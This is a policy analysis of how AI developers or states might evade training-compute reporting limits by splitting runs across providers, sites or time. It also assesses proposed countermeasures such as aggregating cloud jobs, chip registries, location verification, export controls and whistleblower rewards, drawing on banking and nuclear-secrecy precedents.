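Money suits this kind of evasion unusually well. $100 notes are interchangeable, so an evader can divide a sum in almost any way and recombine it later without losing value. Unlike the parts of a training run, the parts of the sum don't need to communicate with each other. Criminal cash also mixes easily with legal income, and after that nobody can separate the two by testing the notes.

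Evaders also benefit from having their transactions spread across many institutions. About 335,000 businesses and other filers send reports to FinCEN, and each has only a partial view of what its customers do elsewhere. American law allows financial institutions to share information about suspected laundering, and about 7,200 have registered to do so. In 2025 they mentioned such sharing in about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, only 1.4% of the total.

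FinCEN can link payments made at different banks because all the reports enter one database. An investigator who searches for a name can find payments at several banks, even if no bank knew about the payments at the others. FinCEN can also ask institutions across the country whether they hold accounts or transactions for a suspect. In 2025, it sent out requests about 6,883 people and organisations and received 64,259 positive replies, an average of about nine for each. But this method needs a suspect to start with, so it is much better at uncovering the rest of a scheme than at detecting that one exists.

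Time helps the monitor because an evader who successfully splits payments for years leaves a longer record for investigators to find once a partner talks or an account attracts attention. In 2023, investigators were still opening reports from 2014, although they opened about four times as many from 2022. Structuring is also a crime in itself, so old payments that each looked harmless can become evidence of an offence if the time limit for bringing charges has not passed.

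### TD Bank and the payments nobody checked

All of these replies depend on the bank monitoring transactions. In October 2024, TD Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the laws on monitoring and cash reports. It agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and regulators. FinCEN's share was $1.3 billion, and the case accounts for nearly all the civil penalties in its 2025 review.

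According to the Justice Department, TD's automated monitoring left out all domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts, most cheques and several other types of transaction. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of the bank's transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. If suspicious payments were spread evenly across the bank's business, software that caught 90% of the suspicious payments it examined would have caught about 7% of all suspicious payments, and perfect software would have caught 8%.

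Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023 without having to defeat a sophisticated detector. Employees noticed some of the activity, and a few took bribes to help. In one network, Da Ying Sze and others deposited cash in amounts far above the reporting limit. The bank filed cash reports, but more than 500 of them, covering over $400 million, did not name Sze as the depositor, so an investigator searching for his name would not have found them.

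The Justice Department said TD had held down spending on its controls for years, even as its business and risks grew. Banks have an incentive to do this because they pay for their own monitoring and lose customers if they investigate them too eagerly, while the harm from laundering falls mainly on other people. Large penalties can change that incentive, but they also encourage banks to file reports to protect themselves. In June 2026 a group of lawmakers complained in a letter that this was already happening, and put the financial sector's compliance costs at $59 billion a year (summarised in Orrick, 2026). FinCEN had already proposed judging banks more by whether their programmes work than by how much paperwork they produce, and the lawmakers urged it to finish the rule. To judge whether a programme works, FinCEN's examiners would need to check which payments the bank's software doesn't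 monitor, because a count of the reports filed can't reveal them.

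## Training runs split to stay under reporting limits

A developer could try to stay under a reporting limit by splitting a training run, much as money launderers split cash deposits. Researchers call this compute structuring. Many developers rent chips over the internet from cloud providers, and each provider knows only about the work on its own machines. If a developer divided a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among three providers, each would record 4 × 10^25 FLOP, below California's limit of 10^26.

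Splitting a run does not change the developer's legal duties, because the EU and California both count the later fine-tuning of a model as well as its original training. But developers calculate the total themselves. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, American cloud providers have no binding obligation to verify who their customers are or to share that information with the government. They probably know a fair amount about their largest customers, but Chinese organisations have still used American clouds to access chips they are not allowed to buy.

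A developer who wanted to hide a training run on rented computers today could therefore leave it undeclared, and would gain little from splitting it. Splitting becomes useful once someone starts counting the computing power that runs use. The evidence on splitting so far comes from proposals, computer models and a few training runs that nobody tried to hide.

### Splitting in time and across sites

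A developer can split a run in time by training the model for a while, saving its weights, and later continuing from them in a new job, perhaps with another provider. Developers already save weights at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run to a fault. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes this as the most straightforward and affordable form of structuring, because the technical work stays almost the same.

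A developer can also split a run across sites working in parallel. Each site holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the training data, and exchanges updates with the others to keep the copies in sync. In ordinary training, the sites exchange updates after every batch, and each update is about as large as the model. For a model with 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each, that is about 200 gigabytes. Sending one update over a connection that uploads 60 megabits a second would take more than seven hours. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over the internet would take 5,000 years.

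Newer methods avoid most of this traffic. Each copy of the model trains alone for many batches before it exchanges anything, and software compresses what it sends. In INTELLECT-1, a public run, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes (Kryś and colleagues, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025). Sastry and colleagues wrote in a 2024 footnote that training spread over many data centres might make AI computing harder to detect if it became more practical.

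### A detector that adds up the jobs

GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that cloud providers can see how much computing a customer uses and can refuse customers who fail an identity check, whereas a company that sells chips has no control over later owners.

Seferis and Fist designed a detector around such records. They assume that fewer than ten providers have enough chips to train a leading model, and that nobody would spend more than about 18 months training one. For the detector to work, each provider must know its customers and record which chips a job uses, how long it runs, how fast its machines exchange data, and how much data enters and leaves. It does not have to read the customer's code or training data. The providers must also report large jobs to one another or to a central authority, with an identifier in place of each customer's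 name.

Providers already collect most of these measurements but do not share them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed identity checks modelled on those in banking, and three years later the United States still does not require them. The assumption about ten providers is also weaker than it looks, because it counts only companies that could host a whole run. Part of a run needs fewer chips, so more companies could host it, and the authority would need reports from all of them.

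The detector first flags a job as potential training if its total computation, its speed or the data rate between its machines exceeds the threshold for that measure. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total computation at 10^24 FLOP where the legal limit is 10^26 FLOP, so that the detector still flags a part as small as a hundredth of a forbidden run.

The detector then adds up each customer's jobs. Jobs that follow one another go into the same total, and jobs that run at the same time join it if they exchange more than a set amount of data. Suppose one customer rents chips from three invented providers:

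| Job | Provider | Days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 1–60 | 3 × 10^25 |
| B | South | 61–120 | 3 × 10^25 |
| C | North | 121–180 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| D | East | 121–180 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

No job comes near 10^26 FLOP, and the largest of the three records, North's, totals only 5.5 × 10^25. The shared total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and passes the limit on day 168, but only if jobs C and D exchange enough data for the detector to link them. Without that link, the detector would add only one of them to A and B, reach a total of 8.5 × 10^25, and raise no alarm.

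### Why the detector also limits the rate

An alarm on day 168 leaves the authority 12 days to act before training ends. The alarm can come earlier if the customer books jobs in advance, because the detector also counts jobs that have not started. But Seferis and Fist also propose a second test, which limits how fast a customer can compute. They would set the limit so low that training a leading model within it would take at least three or four years.

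Performing 10^26 FLOP over three years takes about 1.06 × 10^18 operations a second, which about 2,600 H100s can sustain at 40% of their peak speed. Job A in the example runs more than five times as fast, so the detector could flag it almost as soon as it began. Dividing the run into shorter jobs would not help the customer avoid detection, because the customer would still have to compute just as fast.

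An evader who stays below the rate limit has to train for more than three years. Seferis and Fist call this "effectively safe", because leading models will have advanced by then and governments will have had time to react. As with Parshall's two-year window, the delay works against an evader who wants to keep up with rivals, but not against one who wants a particular dangerous ability. This problem gets worse as algorithms improve, because the same three years of permitted computing will produce a more capable model. Seferis and Fist accept that experts would have to keep revising the thresholds.

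The low rate limit will also flag many innocent customers. A company that answers users' questions on 3,000 rented H100s exceeds it every day. Seferis and Fist think the false alarms are acceptable because only a few companies can finance leading models, but the detector flags anyone who computes fast enough. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The world has some 20 million leading chips, so the other half could supply almost 4,000 customers with 2,600 chips each. The true number is surely lower, since some customers use far more chips and many chips are never rented out.

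The problem grows quickly as the legal limit falls. The same arithmetic gives a rate limit of about 260 H100s for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 26 for the treaty draft's 10^24. At 26 chips, the detector would flag a large share of the businesses and universities that do serious work with AI.

Adding up successive jobs also causes false alarms. The detector doesn't check whether a later job continued from an earlier job's weights, so a university that ran 100 unrelated experiments of 10^24 FLOP each would reach California's limit.

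Seferis and Fist did not run the detector on real or simulated records, so how often any of this would happen is unknown. They argue, case by case, that each way of splitting a run would cross one of the thresholds if the assumptions hold. They give no detection rate or false alarm rate, and an authority would need both to decide how many inspectors to hire.

### Can a disguise only add activity?

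An evader might also try to disguise each job as something other than training. Seferis and Fist argue that this cannot help, because an evader can add fake activity to a job but can never reduce the computation, speed or bandwidth that the training needs.

The evidence suggests that providers can track a customer's total computation even when the customer disguises the work. A provider knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, and nothing the customer runs on them can change that record. Disguise also tends to increase the total. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried kept the chips working at full speed but needed 93–267% more computation to produce an equally good small model, so it would bring an evader closer to the reporting threshold.

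An evader who is willing to wait can always compute more slowly. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises all slowed training. Seferis and Fist rule out a patient evader by assuming that developers are in a hurry, so their claim holds only if that assumption is true.

The claim fails for bandwidth. Seferis and Fist themselves cite experiments in which separate sites trained a model about as well as usual while exchanging roughly 500 times less data. Although this is arguably a new way of training rather than a disguise, it has the same effect on a bandwidth measurement.

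Their detector can still work without one of its measurements, because exceeding any one threshold is enough to flag a job. The same rule means it cannot tell training from other heavy use, so somebody has to examine the flagged jobs more closely, perhaps with the power meters and classifiers from declared data centres. Those tools respond to the pattern of the work as well as its amount, and an evader can disrupt the pattern by adding work. Kimpson and colleagues' disguise hid most of the five-minute recordings even though it added computation.

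### Sites that barely communicate

Seferis and Fist say their detector would fail if several sites could train parts of a model while exchanging almost nothing, because it would have no basis for adding their jobs together. Their example is a mixture of experts, a model made of specialised parts, only some of which process each piece of text. Researchers have trained such parts separately and combined them at the end, though only on a small scale. Detection would be harder still if each part needed only a small job.

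They considered this unlikely to defeat the detector soon, for two reasons. First, even a thousandfold reduction leaves a lot of data to exchange when the model is very large, which is still true. Second, they expected the exchanges to happen at regular intervals, which a monitor could recognise. This second reason now looks weaker, because Kryś and colleagues argue that an evader could lengthen or vary the intervals to blur the pattern. They add that linked jobs would be hard to spot in any case unless providers share information.

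Seferis and Fist also noted that the experiments they knew of used models with at most a billion weights. Since then, other teams have trained models about a hundred times larger over the internet. Large companies are also working on these methods. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Decoupled DiLoCo, a system that can train across distant sites using internet-speed connections and combine different generations of chips in one run.

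Companies have lawful reasons to split a training run across sites. For example, a single site may not be able to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, about 100 times the size of the largest known run. Rahman summarises the plan as 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable. In *Pooling Europe's compute* (2026), Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend distributed training so that Europe can build leading models with the sites it has.

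None of those projects would be hidden, and data centres of that size would be easy to find. But the projects weaken one of the detector's clues. Seferis and Fist wrote that a training job normally has no reason to exchange data with the outside world, so any that does is suspicious. If honest developers start to link their sites, the monitor will have to distinguish forbidden exchanges from many permitted ones.

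### How large a run over the internet has been

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, appears to be the largest training run over the internet with a published compute total. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin et al., 2026) describes training the model, which has 72 billion weights, on chips owned by separate participants who could join without approval. Rahman puts the total at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that the largest known training run of any kind, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

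| Run or limit | FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Ban in the treaty draft | 10^24 | 2 |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 21 |
| California threshold | 10^26 | 210 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | about 1,000 |

According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a factor of 1,000 is a little over four years of growth. Newer models may have used more computation than Grok 4, which would widen the gap. Covenant-72B's quality is consistent with this gap. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, judged that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024, but that it was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

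*Orion-100B*, by Cruz, describes at least one larger model, with 100 billion weights, which the company Macrocosmos trained over the internet at about 65% of the speed of a comparable data centre. But Cruz calls it an early pre-training run, and the model would have to process about 800 billion tokens to match Covenant-72B's total.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B was preparing a model with a trillion weights. Training it on as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on would take up to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the treaty draft's limit but below the European one. Nobody appears to have announced that the run is complete.

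These runs are evidence that scattered chips can train a model together, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could keep the work secret, because their organisers wanted attention. They also don't set an upper limit on what is possible, because the companies that can afford the largest runs have their own data centres and, for now, little reason to scatter their chips.

### What a model of larger runs predicts

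Rahman built a computer model of distributed training to estimate what a determined evader might achieve. The model predicts that runs split among clusters too small to need registration could exceed every compute threshold now in force or proposed, though at a higher cost than training at one site.

The model's main efficiency estimates come from experiments much smaller than the runs it describes. The experiments used at most 16 copies of an AI model and 16 billion weights, and Rahman extends the results to up to 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B, which appeared after he built the first version, gives some reason to trust the extension because it lost less efficiency than several of his assumptions implied. Rahman considers the general finding sound but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

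Some of Rahman's assumptions favour the evader. He assumes that there is enough fresh text for the largest runs, and that the evader will train for up to two years while others look for the evader's sites. Before he compares a run with the legal thresholds, he deducts the computation that splitting wastes. He does not deduct the loss from training a model that is too small for the amount of computation, which small sites often force the evader to do. A distributed run above a legal threshold may therefore produce a model that a single site could match with much less computation.

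Rahman's evader, unlike the one in Seferis and Fist's paper, owns his chips and keeps them in many small places. No cloud provider has a record of what the chips do, so adding up customers' jobs would not find him.

### Watching the traffic

Seferis and Fist expect the data exchanged between sites to expose a split run, while Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would hardly work. He calculates that each site in a run above 10^25 FLOP could need less bandwidth than an average American home connection provides. Nearly all traffic is encrypted, so a monitor would have to rely on volume and destination. According to Rahman, an evader could disguise both without slowing the training.

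Much of the disagreement about network traffic comes from considering different observers. A cloud provider knows that a stream of data comes from a job on thousands of its own chips, and can compare it with the traffic from that customer's other jobs. An internet provider sees an encrypted connection from one building among millions and doesn't know the building contains AI chips. So traffic could be a useful clue in a rented data centre but nearly useless in a search for unregistered sites.

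They mainly disagree about how much data a large run has to exchange. The newer evidence favours Rahman. Covenant-72B's training run compressed its updates more than a hundredfold with almost no loss of quality, and its chips were computing 94.5% of the time. But neither side has tested a traffic detector on a distributed run, and Rahman says more research is needed to find out whether any such method could work.

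### How Rahman rates the countermeasures

Rahman judged how well six measures would work if a government or group of states introduced them, and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against companies and other non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
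| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not outputs of the computer model. Rahman thinks a speed cap would seriously hamper a company if it could be enforced, but elsewhere in the paper he calls caps "likely ineffective", because a fast connection costs almost nothing compared with the chips and there are too many customers to check.

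No measure scores above "medium" against a state. Rahman relies on combining several, since a measure that forces the evader to run more sites also creates more purchases to trace and more employees who might talk. He concludes that the combination makes distributed runs monitorable again, but the ratings alone don't justify that much confidence, and he doesn't estimate the joint chance of detection.

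A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, may find evidence that leads to the other sites in a split training run. But a run that uses newer training methods can continue after losing some of its sites, and operators of the remaining sites may have time to react. Rahman therefore advises inspectors to coordinate visits to all the suspected sites.

### A new definition of a cluster

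The memory limit in the table is a change to Scher and colleagues' treaty draft. Rahman works with them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to halt the development of superhuman AI. The draft originally set a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which counted only computing capacity. It treated chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, had links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or worked together over a network.

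The draft counted chips that work together as one cluster, however far apart they were, so a distributed run was already illegal. The rule was hard to enforce because, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains, the owner of a small group of chips could deny that it belonged to a larger cluster. The drafters had picked 25 gigabits a second because almost no home or office has a connection that fast, and they believed slower connections were impractical for training.

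The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, which is what 16 H100s have. Memory matters because a site has to hold the model's weights while it trains them. Chips differ in how much memory they have relative to their speed, so under the old rule some unregistered clusters could hold far larger models than others. An evader who stays under the memory limit has to train a smaller model, which uses computation less efficiently, or divide the model among several sites, which requires much more communication.

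MIRI's April 2026 post and Rahman's May paper both say that an evader would then need about five times as many sites. The post says that the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, while the paper gives an increase of roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The two figures may refer to runs of different sizes, but there is no explanation of the difference in either text. The paper's figure is better to use because it is more recent and the paper states the size of the run.

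A state that expects a decisive advantage might accept even a doubled cost. The number of sites probably matters more. If each site has an independent 1% chance of exposing the operation, the chance that at least one does so is 18% with 20 sites and 63% with 100. Real risks are not independent, since one careful or careless team may run many sites, but more sites still give the monitor more chances to detect the operation.

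The post says the change closes the loophole. Rahman's paper makes the more modest and defensible claim that evasion remains possible but becomes expensive and complicated. The owner of a small cluster can still deny any connection to other clusters, and the memory limit gives an inspector no new way to prove that one exists.

Rahman expects the memory limit to be a small burden because ordinary research computers and standard servers with eight H100s have at most half that much memory. But by his figures, Nvidia's newer chips have 192 gigabytes each, so a single server with eight of them would exceed both the memory limit and the older limit on computing capacity. As such servers become common, the treaty's authority would have to register many owners who have only one machine.

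## Chip records, purchases and insiders

An evader who owns his chips and spreads them over many small sites leaves no cloud records and only faint signals. But he still has to get the chips, and people have to install and run them. A monitor can look for evidence of these activities before a training run starts and long after it ends.

### Counting chips from the factory

Very few companies can make leading AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the most advanced machines for making them come from one Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors could therefore count chips as they leave a few factories, rather than search whole countries for finished data centres.

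A registry would give each chip a hard-to-forge identity number and record its owner and location until the chip is destroyed. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check a random sample of chips against these records. Suppose a registry listed all of the world's 20.2 million leading chips and an evader had secretly moved 3,900 of them, enough H100s to perform 10^26 FLOP in two years. Inspectors would have to check about 15,500 random chips from the registry to have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, they would have to check ten times as many.

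Some chips disappear for legitimate reasons, which gives the evader cover. If owners worldwide scrapped 1% of their chips each year, they would report about 200,000 chips as scrapped, some 50 times as many as this evader needs. The registry would have to check reports of destruction as carefully as sales. Baker and colleagues also say the rules could exempt owners of small numbers of chips, but that exemption would leave a gap for distributed runs.

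Governments can look for unrecorded chips in trade and payment data. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose comparing a region's chip imports with what its declared data centres need, and having banks flag large purchases of AI hardware. They acknowledge that older chips, domestically made chips and shell companies could defeat these checks. A country that makes its own chips is the hardest case, because the monitor can count them only if that country lets inspectors into its factories.

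### Checking where a chip is

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the message and reply together take no longer than that, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Detours, busy equipment or an evader can delay the reply, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away. However, an evader can't make the reply arrive sooner than the distance allows.

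Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software combines server readings with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*), about half a percent of the world's leading chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts.

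Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle of that radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometres. The check can therefore show that a chip is in Singapore rather than Shanghai, which is what enforcing export controls requires, but not which building the chip is in or what it is computing.

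The check also fails if the evader can copy the chip's secret key, because another machine could then answer in the chip's place. Baker and colleagues describe the record of such hardware security as "mixed at best". In 2020, for example, a team that included a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. A monitor would also want to visit occasionally to confirm that the chip is where its replies suggest.

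### What Congress is considering

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), verification could rely on inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him they could track the chips, though never in writing. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds supports Foster's claim that tracking is feasible, but it doesn't show whether the checks would withstand a determined evader.

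The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances looked good. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and related bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach this one and two others to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The other two would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chip-making machines. As Faisal describes them, none of the three would pay informants.

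Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that in the version a House committee passed in March, inspections are only one of several options and are described as "periodic". If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move chips beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, since every calculation about random checks in this field assumes that the evader can't predict them.

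The same version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and applies it to chips that are exported or change hands abroad. Chips already installed in a foreign data centre would apparently not be covered until somebody moved or sold them, and chips that never leave the United States would not be covered at all. The bill would help catch smugglers, but it would not create the full registry that a compute limit needs.

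### What smuggling reveals

The export controls give a rough idea of how well governments can track chips now. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian agency Sputnik's Chinese-language summary of an American news report. At Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 per H100, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. Servers contain many other parts, so the real number was probably lower. But even half as many H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three months.

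If the charges are true, as many chips as a leading training run uses can cross a border that the world's main chip-exporting government is trying to close to them. The case also suggests that only a few people may need to know the whole plan to move a large stock of chips, although others may have helped unknowingly.

Nobody has a reliable count of the shipments that investigators missed. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The scale of the smuggling was still unknown after the hearing, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026).

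Investigations can also be slow. In 2024, Commerce Department officials began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspected of routing chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings by 1 December 2026, and notes that a listing on its site is not a finding of wrongdoing. An inquiry that takes two years would end too late to stop even the longest hidden run that Rahman considers worthwhile.

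In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chip exports to third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if they file reports. The rule also restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers.

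### Chips sold before counting begins

Even a perfect registry would start with a large gap, because the 20.2 million leading chips already in use have no common record. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that puts Nvidia's H100 shipments at half a million in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024, so most of the chips now in use were probably shipped later. Every month without a registry adds more chips that a monitor will later have to trace.

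Baker and colleagues think a monitor could verify the owners and locations of many existing chips after the fact. Sales records would help, since a company that bought 10,000 chips and registered only 9,000 would have to explain the difference. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly guess that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. If only 1% of the world's chips stayed off the register, that would be about 200,000 chips. If all of them were H100s, they could complete six simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP each in three months.

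Better algorithms keep old chips useful to an evader who wants a model of fixed ability, so newer chips alone won't solve this problem. At the rate of improvement quoted in the first section, if 3,900 unregistered H100s need two years to train a model today, then three years from now they could train an equally able one in about six weeks.

Replacing the old chips with ones that have trustworthy security features would close the gap only if owners handed over the old chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

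### More sites mean more people

Large AI projects involve many people who could report them. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three well-known models.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The developers defined "contributor" in different ways, and the lists probably leave out builders, technicians and suppliers' staff. The lists are also a poor guide to the smallest team that could do the job, because an evader who copies published methods needs fewer researchers, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over more of the engineering work.

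Splitting a run across sites pushes the number of people who know about it back up. Each site needs a building, cooling equipment, an internet connection and somebody to repair the machines, and a supplier learns something from each purchase. Suppose a project employs 300 people at one site, and splitting it among 130 sites adds two people per site. The table shows the chance that at least one person informs the monitor during a two-year run, if each decides independently.

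| People who know | Each has a 0.1% chance of informing per year | Each has a 1% chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 63% |
| 300 | 45% | 99.8% |
| 560 | 67% | over 99.9% |

The result depends far more on insiders' loyalty than on the number of sites, and nobody knows how likely an insider is to report a secret AI project. People at small sites may also know very little. A technician who replaces a faulty server in a factory basement can report that the server exists, but may not know that it is being used for a forbidden training run.

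### Paying people to talk

Rewards can make employees more likely to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three informants revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million, and the informants received $83 million, or 20%.

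The penalty limits the size of a reward calculated this way. California's SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million, so an informant would receive at most $300,000, which may not compensate a senior AI researcher for a lost career. The European fine of €300 million in the earlier example would yield a reward of €30 million to €90 million. Raising the penalty therefore deters an evader both directly and by increasing the reward his employees could receive for exposing him.

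The SEC's successful cases don't show how many frauds employees never reported. The scheme also benefits from informants living in a country whose government wants their information, can collect the penalty and will protect them.

When a government is the evader, all three conditions may fail. It can choose staff for their loyalty, watch them, block their contact with foreigners and punish their families. A foreign monitor could pay informants from its own budget, but they would have to get out of the country to spend the money safely. Wasil et al. and Baker et al. both suggest that the monitor regularly meet employees in person, so that workers don't have to find a secret way to make contact. However, the state has to agree to these meetings, and they would reach only the staff of sites it has declared.

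### Secrets that thousands of people kept

Nuclear history suggests that states can keep very large projects hidden for years. In the mid-1950s, Israel secretly decided to create the option of building nuclear weapons. It made a deal with France in 1957 and then began excavating a reactor site near the desert town of Dimona. The American government did not recognise what Israel was building until the last months of 1960. The historians Avner Cohen and Bill Burr, quoted in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, put the delay at more than five years from the decision and at least two from the start of excavation.

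Cohen and Burr argue that discovering the project even a year earlier might have allowed the United States to press France and Norway to stop supplying it. By late 1960 the project was less fragile. The delay mattered because the chance to prevent the project disappeared long before Israel had a bomb. Two years of unnoticed construction would be just as harmful for a monitor of AI computing, since a hidden data centre could finish a forbidden run in far less time.

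Finding the site didn't settle what Israel had made there either. West German intelligence estimated in 1974 that Israel had enough plutonium for four or five bombs, raised the figure to 15 in 1981, and still had no proof of working weapons in 1985. East German military intelligence claimed in 1988 that Israel had exactly 20 warheads, but East Germany's other main spy service remained unsure.

*Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016), a RAND doctoral dissertation, examines how Iraq, South Africa and India misled American analysts, as Israel had about Dimona. South Africa built a handful of nuclear weapons and took them apart before it told the world about them in 1993. American officials learned of India's 1998 test from CNN. In all three cases, American officials already knew that the country wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but not how far its program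 had progressed.

According to the dissertation, each deception lasted years and involved thousands of people. These cases make the table above look optimistic. A project with 1,000 people has even odds of staying secret for five years if each person has only about a 1-in-7,000 chance of exposing it in any year. States may keep the chance that low by telling most workers only what they need to know for their jobs.

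These failures are famous, so they make intelligence agencies look worse than they usually are. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, compared Cold War estimates of nuclear programmes with what historians later learned. American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. An agency can also be right about many countries that are hiding nothing, so these rates don't measure the chance of catching a hidden project.

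The pattern of errors is more worrying for a monitor, because since the 1960s agencies have underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it. They also did worse with large, complex programmes and with those that relied on imports, although Bollfrass had expected imports to make a programme easier to follow. A hidden AI project that bought its chips abroad could have the same confusing mixture of civilian and secret purchases.

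### Adding up imperfect checks

A monitor can use several of these methods at once. If three independent checks each miss half of all violations, only 12.5% of violations (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) will escape all three. Six such checks would miss only 1.6%.

The calculation fails if one deception can defeat several checks at once. A forged purchase record, for example, could mislead the registry, the customs office and an auditor who relies on the same document. The next table keeps each check's own miss rate at 50%, but assumes that a single deception defeats all the checks in some share of cases and that the checks are independent in the rest.

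| Cases in which one deception defeats every check | Missed by all of three checks | Missed by all of six checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 24% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |

If the same deception defeats every check in 20% of cases, doubling the checks from three to six lowers the miss rate only from 24% to 20%. The monitor would gain more by adding one check that this deception can't defeat.

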